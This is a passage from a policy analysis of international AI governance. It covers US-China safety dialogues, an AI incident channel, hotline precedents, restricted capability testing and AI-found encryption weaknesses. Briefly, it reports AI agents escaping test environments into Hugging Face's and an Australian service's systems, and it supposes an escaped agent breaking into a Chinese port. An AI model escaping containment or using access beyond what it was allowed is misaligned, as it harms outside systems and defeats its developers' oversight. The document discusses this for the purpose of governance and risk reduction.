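Defenders of an alliance answer first that it would still cover most of the technology. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If American developers are likely to create the most dangerous capabilities first, rules for them alone would be useful. The same figures also mean that WAICO could do little about frontier models without the Americans.

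The second answer is that the threat of losing market access can make outsiders follow the rules. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore the standards risk being blacklisted, which damages their banks' foreign business. China was not a founder but joined in 2007, so a group started by rich democracies can later admit a rival that has reason to adopt its rules.

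Money laundering is an easier problem in one respect, because a blacklisted bank still needs other banks to move its money, while someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need its developer. Member states could forbid cloud companies to host models that had failed the tests. That would deter most businesses from using them, but not a hostile state or a criminal group with its own chips. Market access would therefore give Chinese companies a reason to test models they want to sell in member countries, but little reason to test those they give away.

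### Benefits for the established companies

The companies that propose the rules would also find them easiest to follow. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers mostly don't. Critics quoted by Axios fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Nguyen and colleagues also see a problem with a regulator funded by AI companies, which they compare to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008.

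Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities unless they built a frontier model. A new company would therefore face the full process just as it became a serious competitor. Hassabis also wants companies to fix critical flaws after release, which open-weight developers could not do for copies that other people had already downloaded.

Better design could reduce the conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would let the companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards, and would have outside institutions that serve the public interest run the evaluations. They would also tie the companies' funding to guaranteed access, so that a developer could not withdraw its money or its cooperation when it disliked a result. These safeguards would make the tests more credible but would do little to reduce the cost of certification for a small company.

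### Dependence on Washington

The June order made American leadership less appealing to the allies it was meant to attract. Three days before the lunch, Carney compared dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. On 16 June, Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed a motion, *MOTIE VAN DEM LEDEN KLOS EN DASSEN*, stating that the availability of AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions. They wanted the government to help build European computing power, research and talent.

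The Dutch government accepted the critics' account. In August the state secretary for economic affairs confirmed in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (2026) that European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no right of appeal. European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) went further and demanded an emergency summit on AI sovereignty. The forum is an industry group whose members could gain from more European spending, but Europe's dependence is still real.

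Supporters of a US-led body can reply that US allies already depend on American models, and that joining would at least give them a voice. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to reserve seats for allied governments, because officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will otherwise hesitate to accept an American body funded by industry. A seat would help allies influence the tests, but it would not have prevented the June cutoff, because the Commerce Department used export law, over which a standards body would have no authority. To answer the objection fully, Washington would have to limit its own power to cut allies off, and none of the American executives' published plans appears to require that.

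### Membership and powers compared

| Plan | Who is in | Who is out | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition (June 2026) | The United States and partner countries | China, at least from the chip trade | Members could withhold chips, parts and perhaps model access |
| Altman's forum (2026) | Countries and companies that meet its standards, under American leadership | Nobody by name | Compliance, by withholding models and markets |
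| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | American developers and federal agencies | Foreign governments, unless they get reserved seats | Nothing at first; later, a passed test before deployment in the United States |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nobody formally; the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September | Nothing; the UN institution it suggests might verify compliance |
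| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups at first | Nobody formally; neither the American nor the Chinese government was a first signatory | Nothing beyond what national authorities require |
| Carney's technology stability board (proposed September 2026) | Undecided; Canada has approached the G7 | Undecided | Tests before release, with no stated penalty |
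| China's WAICO (founded July 2026) | 29 founding states, including China and Kazakhstan | Nobody formally; the United States and nearly all its Pax Silica partners are outside | No known power over developers |

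## What can rivals discuss in general safety talks?

China signed the first international declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023. The next day Britain held a smaller meeting on testing the models, and China was not on the list of governments that took part. Talks that include rivals have mostly kept to general dangers like those discussed on the first day. These talks have produced declarations, a shared sentence about nuclear weapons and, in September 2026, an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about AI accidents.

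### China at the summits and the UN

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session of the Bletchley summit. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also invited. The 28 countries and the EU that endorsed the declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to keep talking but made no commitments that anyone could check.

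Ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers attended the second day's session on testing. The governments agreed that they should take part in testing models before release. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had warned that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions among like-minded countries. Russia was absent on both days.

China and its rivals kept attending later summits even when they did not all sign the same text. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign its statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech there.

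Bletchley also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments, including one nominated by China. The panel's work suits general dialogue because it reviews published research and doesn't require anyone to share secrets.

In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution at the United Nations on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries. The General Assembly then created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every member state, including Russia, can attend. Governments can join easily because the mandate excludes military AI and the co-chairs only summarize the discussion, so no government has to accept a text it dislikes. Excluding military AI also leaves out the subjects on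 which the United States, China and Russia most need to understand each other.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The American side included technology specialists from the White House and the State Department. Yang Tao, a senior diplomat responsible for relations with North America, led the Chinese side. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions.

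Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called such talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides said they wanted to continue, but they issued no joint statement and never announced a second round.

The contacts did produce one specific commitment. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments stated in their separate accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge in 2022, so only China's commitment was new, and Russia had not made one.

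Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses Cold War crises to explain why the pledge matters. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty judged the alarm to be false. An AI system trained on the military doctrine of the time might have recommended a launch. The Lima pledge would forbid giving such a system the final decision. It does not settle how far AI may shape the warnings and options presented to the human who decides, and neither side can inspect the other's command system. Both governments probably intended to keep humans in charge anyway, so they gave up almost nothing by making the pledge.

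### Scientists' dialogues

Unofficial meetings can go further because the participants do not commit their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western researchers such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton with Chinese colleagues including Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. In March 2024 the group proposed "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.

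A second series of meetings is older and closer to officials. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua have worked together on AI since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These meetings discussed human control of nuclear weapons years before the leaders did. The timing suggests that the experts may have helped bring about the Lima statement, but it doesn't prove it, and American officials had their own reasons to seek the statement. The experts' clearest contribution is a shared vocabulary, which lets officials spend less time working out what the other side means by "loss of control" when they meet.

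### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The official talks lapsed when President Trump took office in January 2025. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a former official who had urged Trump's team to continue them describes the team's attitude as "far more laissez-faire". According to the article, attitudes changed because of Mythos, the Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws. Its appearance in April 2026 alarmed both governments, and officials quietly began to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

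After that visit, China announced that the two countries would start an official AI dialogue. They signed nothing on AI (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The first session came four months later.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York in September, during trade talks. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not discussed and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China officially described the discussion as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), nearly the same words it used in 2024.

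Xi arrived in Washington three days later. He told Trump that their countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account summarised in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Although Trump was publicly resisting new limits on AI at the time, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two sides would hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

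The American fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two commitments in almost identical words, but uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", which Trump thinks makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese list uses "AI" and doesn't mention this agreement. The difference could become a practical problem if, for example, a modest AI system caused a power cut. A Chinese official might expect a call about it, while an American official might decide that no call was needed because nothing "superintelligent" was involved.

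The Chinese list also mentions a plan for the two armed forces to agree on a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This plan is separate from the AI channel, but an AI accident that looked like an attack would probably concern both.

### What happened at Shenzhen

Nine days before the next meeting, Bessent said in a speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject.

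Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xinhua's official English account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for US-China relations in general. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. It keeps Trump's term for his remarks but uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's. Neither version mentions guardrails or military AI.

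Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warnings that regulation could hold back innovation with Xi's call for human control.

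On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, but his wording varied within the interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and then on "no major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the order to start a war. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that eight days later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

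| Outcome | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | Both governments' written lists, September | A shared agenda |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written lists, September | Staff, a threshold for alerts, a procedure for answering them |
| The term "super intelligence" | American fact sheet | Any sign that China has adopted it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech before Shenzhen | Chinese confirmation |
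| An action plan for relations | Chinese account of Shenzhen | Whether it covers AI |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview after Shenzhen | A definition |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview after Shenzhen | A text, and which decisions it covers |

The 2024 Lima sentence is the stronger commitment on paper because both governments published it, although Bessent's version is broader. China may well agree with Bessent's account, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control, but a general wish for control is easier to accept than a rule about military operations.

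The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel, but there is no public evidence that it works. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. Accounts of the meeting added nothing on these points, though officials may have exchanged telephone numbers in private. The governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue's promised November session, so it is also unclear whether the leaders' meeting was that session. Trump and Xi could announce more in mid-December, when they are due to meet again in Miami.

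### Why rivals can take part

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gets out of an American developer's test environment and starts breaking into a Chinese port's network. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American servers but cannot tell whether a company has lost control of its software or an intelligence agency has begun an attack.

A short message could help by giving the time, the internet addresses involved and the fact that the developer has now shut the agent down. Chinese engineers could use this to clean up their network, and Chinese generals would have less reason to prepare a response. The Americans would not have to reveal the model's weights, how the developer trained it, or which software flaws it used. They would reveal that an American model can break into a port, but the port's engineers would already know that.

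Accidents of this kind are plausible. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, argues for sustained communication between Washington and Beijing, citing an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither accident involved a Chinese victim, but a future one could.

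This shared fear is why even "cheap talk" can be useful. Game theorists use the term for statements that bind nobody and require no sacrifice to make. In the suppliers' dilemma described earlier, a promise to refuse sales means little on its own, because a supplier gains by making the promise and then selling. Two states that want to avoid an accidental war are more like two drivers meeting on a narrow road. Each benefits if the other knows which way it will turn, so neither has much reason to lie.

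The comparison fails if one state does want to attack. It could send a real cyberattack through a company's servers and then report an accident. The receiving government would need evidence, such as the agent's activity logs, and the logs might show exactly how the model got in. An accident report that is harmless to send is therefore hard to believe, and making it credible can require the kind of detail that states keep for restricted work.

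The talks require little of either government, which also explains how Trump could agree to them while rejecting regulation. A channel between governments does not stop any developer from training or releasing a model. The talks give China recognition as one of two leading AI powers and fit its argument that AI needs international cooperation. Neither government has to change its export policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the meeting still went ahead.

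### Agendas, delegations and suspicion

The American and Chinese governments have rarely sent the same kind of officials to discuss the same subject. In 2024 American technology specialists met a Chinese delegation led by a diplomat. In 2026 the US Treasury took the lead (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*), and the first session took place within trade consultations. The dialogue gets senior attention because Treasury Secretary Bessent can reach Trump directly. But the Treasury does not test AI models, and the American office that does is part of the Commerce Department.

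Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that this fragmentation explains why leaders' promises so often fail to produce cooperation. Without agencies to evaluate models, define thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests and authorise the next step, leaders get "a channel rather than a process". American staff also change with each administration, which is roughly what happened to the Geneva talks. The argument is persuasive about delay, but it explains less about the disagreements over purpose, which better organised ministries would still have.

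Tsinghua CISS favours the talks but notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the items. Chinese officials may prefer this because they can't be judged to have missed aims they never published. The lack of a clear agenda also makes it harder for Americans to tell what China would consider a success.

Many Chinese commentators distrust the American motive for the talks. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators believed Washington asked for them because it feared losing the AI race, and expected more controls whatever the talks achieved. The November rule on rented chips probably seemed to confirm that expectation. Americans were also expected to bring up intellectual property in September, and a Chinese developer accused of copying American models could easily see a discussion of "safety" as an attempt to slow it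 down.

Americans have the opposite worry, that China will ask for chips in exchange for talking about safety. The worry is reasonable because China did bring up the restrictions in Geneva, and in 2025 the United States suspended an export rule in return for access to minerals. Holding the AI dialogue alongside the trade talks also makes such a bargain easier to propose. But the public record of 2026 shows no such trade. Officials kept chip controls out of the September session, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports in its headline that each side sees the other as the problem.

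Domestic politics is another obstacle, most visibly in the United States. The president dislikes limits on AI and told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China without special approval, and members who see the AI dialogue as a concession could try to restrict it in a similar way. Chinese opponents are harder to identify because they do not argue in public. The security services and the army would have to approve any alert that revealed a weakness, and either could delay it for crucial hours.

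### Incident channels in other fields

Critics can fairly call most of the statements described here empty, since no government has visibly changed its behaviour in response. An incident channel is a better test of the talks, because states have used such channels for decades to manage nuclear, naval, medical and cyber dangers.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known crisis hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During that crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington still sent urgent messages home by telegram. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recalls that the Soviet ambassador relied on a bicycle messenger to take them to the telegraph office. The two countries used the hotline in several later crises. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, and President Johnson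 used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were taking off only to help the ship. Nobody knows what Soviet commanders would have done without that message, but an AI channel would be meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

Routine use of a communication channel seems to matter more than its equipment. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed day and night that exchange notices of missile launches and other military activity. They exchanged more than 25,000 messages under one arms treaty, New START, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia said it would still announce launches of long-range missiles under an older agreement. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks an AI channel could follow this model if it avoids the original's limitations. One difficulty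 is that the nuclear offices had something to send every week because treaties specified what to report, while the AI agreement has no such list.

The nearest precedent for AI is a cyber warning sent through the same offices on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration told Moscow to stop interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but leaks of stolen emails continued until the vote. Such a channel can correct mistakes but has little effect on deliberate actions.

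Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Officials could adapt this rule for AI by asking, for example, whether a model acted outside its developer's control and whether it reached systems in another country.

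But a clear threshold did not produce prompt reporting when COVID-19 appeared. The WHO learned of the first cluster on 31 December 2019 from a Wuhan health authority's website and a disease-monitoring network, then had to ask Beijing for details. A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourists, and one that reports an AI accident risks embarrassment, new sanctions and lawsuits against its companies. The Soviet Union similarly admitted the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout, though within months it joined other states in a convention on early notification. States may agree to report future accidents because they have just been caught hiding one, but an AI accident may be easier to hide because software releases no radiation that neighbouring countries can measure.

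China's record with crisis lines is the most direct reason for doubt. According to an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing have signed several agreements on such lines, but Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officers may need political approval to speak, and Beijing may fear that a reliable emergency line would encourage the Americans to operate closer to its coast. That fear applies less to AI accidents, which either side's companies could cause without any patrol near the other's territory.

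It is uncertain how much good hotlines did even in the Cold War, since nobody can rerun a crisis without one. *Call me maybe*, a report on hotlines for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, acknowledges this and still considers them worthwhile. A nuclear war would kill so many people that a hotline with only a small chance of stopping one would save many lives on average. That argument applies to AI only for incidents that could lead to war or another catastrophe, and would do very little to justify a hotline for incidents such as a leaked database.

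*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* draws on nuclear, cyber and health precedents to propose a channel that would involve only the two countries, carry limited technical information, impose no enforceable duties and give neither side an advantage. Officials would exchange regular messages even when nothing was wrong, so that an alert would reach people who already knew each other. The design avoids the most common reason for refusing to take part, but it can't make either country report an embarrassing accident.

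Governments launch their own missiles, but a private developer will usually be the first to know that its AI model has escaped. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to state officials, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A report that took 15 days would be useless to the engineers at the Chinese port. For the channel to work, both governments would first need prompt warnings from their own companies.

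## Which work on dangerous capabilities is kept restricted?

Much of the work on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities stays among developers, a few government institutes and intelligence agencies because the details could cause harm if they spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for this kind of risk from true information. Testers have to get the model to do something dangerous, or close to it, and write down what worked, so anyone who reads the full record may learn to do the same. The record usually can't omit these details, whereas an alert about an escaped AI agent can leave out how the agent broke in.

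### What each kind of sharing reveals

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model could help an amateur do dangerous work in biology. Specialists write questions and a marking guide with the correct answers. Testers try different instructions and tools until the model performs as well as it can, a process called elicitation. They then compare its score with the scores of amateurs using an ordinary search engine. A partner would learn almost nothing dangerous from a description of this method alone, but it would learn some of what the specialists know from the marking guide.

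| What a partner receives | What it learns | How it could misuse this |
|---|---|---|
| General methods | How to design a fair test | Hardly at all, since most of this is in published research |
| Test results | How capable the model is, and which feats are possible | To judge how far ahead or behind it is, and where to direct its own research |
| Test contents | Questions, correct answers and the instructions that worked best | To gain expert knowledge, or to train a model for the same tasks |
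| Model access | Whatever it chooses to ask | To collect answers for distillation, or to look for ways past the safeguards |
| Discovered flaws | A weakness in systems that people still use | To attack those systems until someone repairs them |

Institutes often publish their results but withhold the details. The British and American institutes published a score for Kimi K3's simulated attack, but nobody could repeat the attack from that score. Sometimes, though, publishing even the result can be harmful. For example, a mathematician who hears that somebody has found a weakness in a code has a much better reason to look for one.

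Testers also have a reason unrelated to rivals for keeping test questions secret. If a model's training data includes the questions, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and the test no longer measures anything useful.

### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, announced the results of the network's first joint test and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

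The institutes deliberately kept that test to less sensitive subjects. They examined an open-weight model from Meta, which every member could download anyway, for general knowledge, performance in different languages and a tendency to make things up. A later exercise in 2025 included cybersecurity tasks for AI agents, but the testers took them from public collections.

The network now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Russia and Taiwan are not members. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.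 Britain's institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The network's new name reflects a narrower purpose. The British institute describes its job as advancing the science of evaluation (UK AISI 2026), and the network's members discussed that subject with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026. Most of this work belongs in general safety dialogue. A group that only improves measurement could in principle admit China more easily than one that investigates threats. But NIST describes the American institute's international work partly as an effort to "counter authoritarian influence".

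Smaller groups do the restricted work, usually a developer and one or two institutes. In December 2024, for example, the British and American institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model that they had run before its release. Even Britain, the network's coordinator, has no right to see a model, as it found with Mythos 5.1. Access doesn't guarantee a useful test either, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out in its title.

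The US government may see much more than the other members. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He names neither the models nor his sources, so outsiders can't judge how often this happens. If he is right, allied institutes may never see the results of some of the most important tests.

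### China's counterpart

China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It connects existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks, and is a looser body than the British institute, which has a large testing staff of its own. Foreign governments have a Chinese partner to talk to, but it is less clear whom they would ask to test a model.

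The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is one of the Chinese bodies working on these questions. Its head, Zeng Yi, co-led the report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) with a colleague from Renmin University and a researcher from Cambridge. The report was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Contributors included staff at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax, along with British and French experts.

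The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. It also recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They leave out military AI and say they do not speak for any government.

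These recommendations are close to the network's own aims, so disagreement about how to test models probably isn't what keeps China out. The report mainly calls for comparable evidence, which institutes could provide without sharing test contents or unreleased models. Western members have more reason to withhold the test contents and models, which could help China's army or intelligence services.

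### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but seem very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can take impractically long. If someone finds a shortcut for such a problem, every product that relies on that problem becomes weaker at once, and updating one program doesn't protect the others.

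Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some widely used encryption methods. They don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. According to VandeHei, the developers have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

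Developers and the administration had been discussing the work privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then heard from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). None of these accounts mentions a warning to China.

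The companies have also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates could help a rival work out which generation of model was good enough to make the discoveries, and so roughly how much computing power the rival would need.

The US government published a fix without disclosing the flaw. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told them to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but didn't say that anyone had weakened those methods. A Chinese bank could follow the same advice and protect itself without learning how the attack works. But defenders can't tell which of their systems to replace first.

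Secrecy also protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and changing the encryption won't protect what they have already stored. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, while Britain still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The companies may be moving sooner because they know the details and are more worried, or because they have fewer old machines to replace.

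Anthropic handled another cryptographic result differently. On 30 November it published an attack on some lattice-based methods, the family behind several post-quantum standards, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. Criminals could not use the attack because it would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and publication let other researchers check the mathematics. A weakness that someone might exploit with today's computers calls for more caution.

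### Whether to slow the research

Accounts differ on whether the US government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the developers to pause it, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all the developers did so. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputed accounts of such a request. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a request.

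Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, distinguishes caution in publishing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports responsible disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a weakness and respond. But she argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and that a pause would not stop an adversary from making mathematical discoveries, since these don't stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in more spending on cryptography, but her reasoning doesn't depend on it.

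Anthropic and OpenAI reached their findings separately, which is some evidence for her view. If two American companies can find such weaknesses within months of each other, a Chinese developer with a slightly weaker model may soon find them too. The argument for a pause is stronger if China is more likely to steal the work than to repeat it, because a pause would leave no new results to steal. Even then, a pause would give defenders less warning if China made the discovery independently. Tighter security around the findings, which both companies say they have introduced, addresses the risk of theft without reducing that warning.

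### Which safety research rivals could share

The cryptography findings are close to the most sensitive end of restricted work. Most AI safety research is less sensitive, and American and Chinese scientists already do some of it together. Since 2017, China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign author. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for areas where governments and researchers could cooperate more.

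They ask four questions about any proposed cooperation:

- Would it make the world's most capable models more capable, including in harmful ways?
- Would it help the rival to catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other national secrets, such as the layout of a country's digital infrastructure?
- Would it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor in shared software?

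The distinction between the first two matters because a state may accept progress that benefits everyone equally but refuse progress that narrows its own lead. It may also want to avoid some research, even when working alone, if the result would be too dangerous.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply the questions to verification methods, shared protocols, research infrastructure, and model evaluations. They rate each risk by judgement, without measuring it.

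| Area | Raises capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival's capabilities | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

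Verification suits cooperation between rival states because it checks a claim that somebody has already made. A verifier would receive a model and a set of data and confirm or refute the claim that the model was trained on that data, whereas an evaluator might try to discover what the training data was. The parties can also agree beforehand on what a check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

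Some risk remains. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips might also notice how its security works. A state that helps to design the verification tool could build in a secret way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find faults in them. Joint development also makes a state more likely to trust a tool, because its own engineers helped to design it. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out methods for checking limits on such tests.

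Protocols, meaning written procedures and good practice, carry the least risk because they mostly record what all sides already know. Rivals could agree on a definition of an AI incident, which the new American-Chinese incident channel still lacks. They could also write standards for protecting model weights without describing anyone's actual defences. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write standards that favour their own products.

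Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing centre for safety research could also be used to train a model for cyberattacks, though its other users would be more likely to notice than if the work took place in a secret laboratory.

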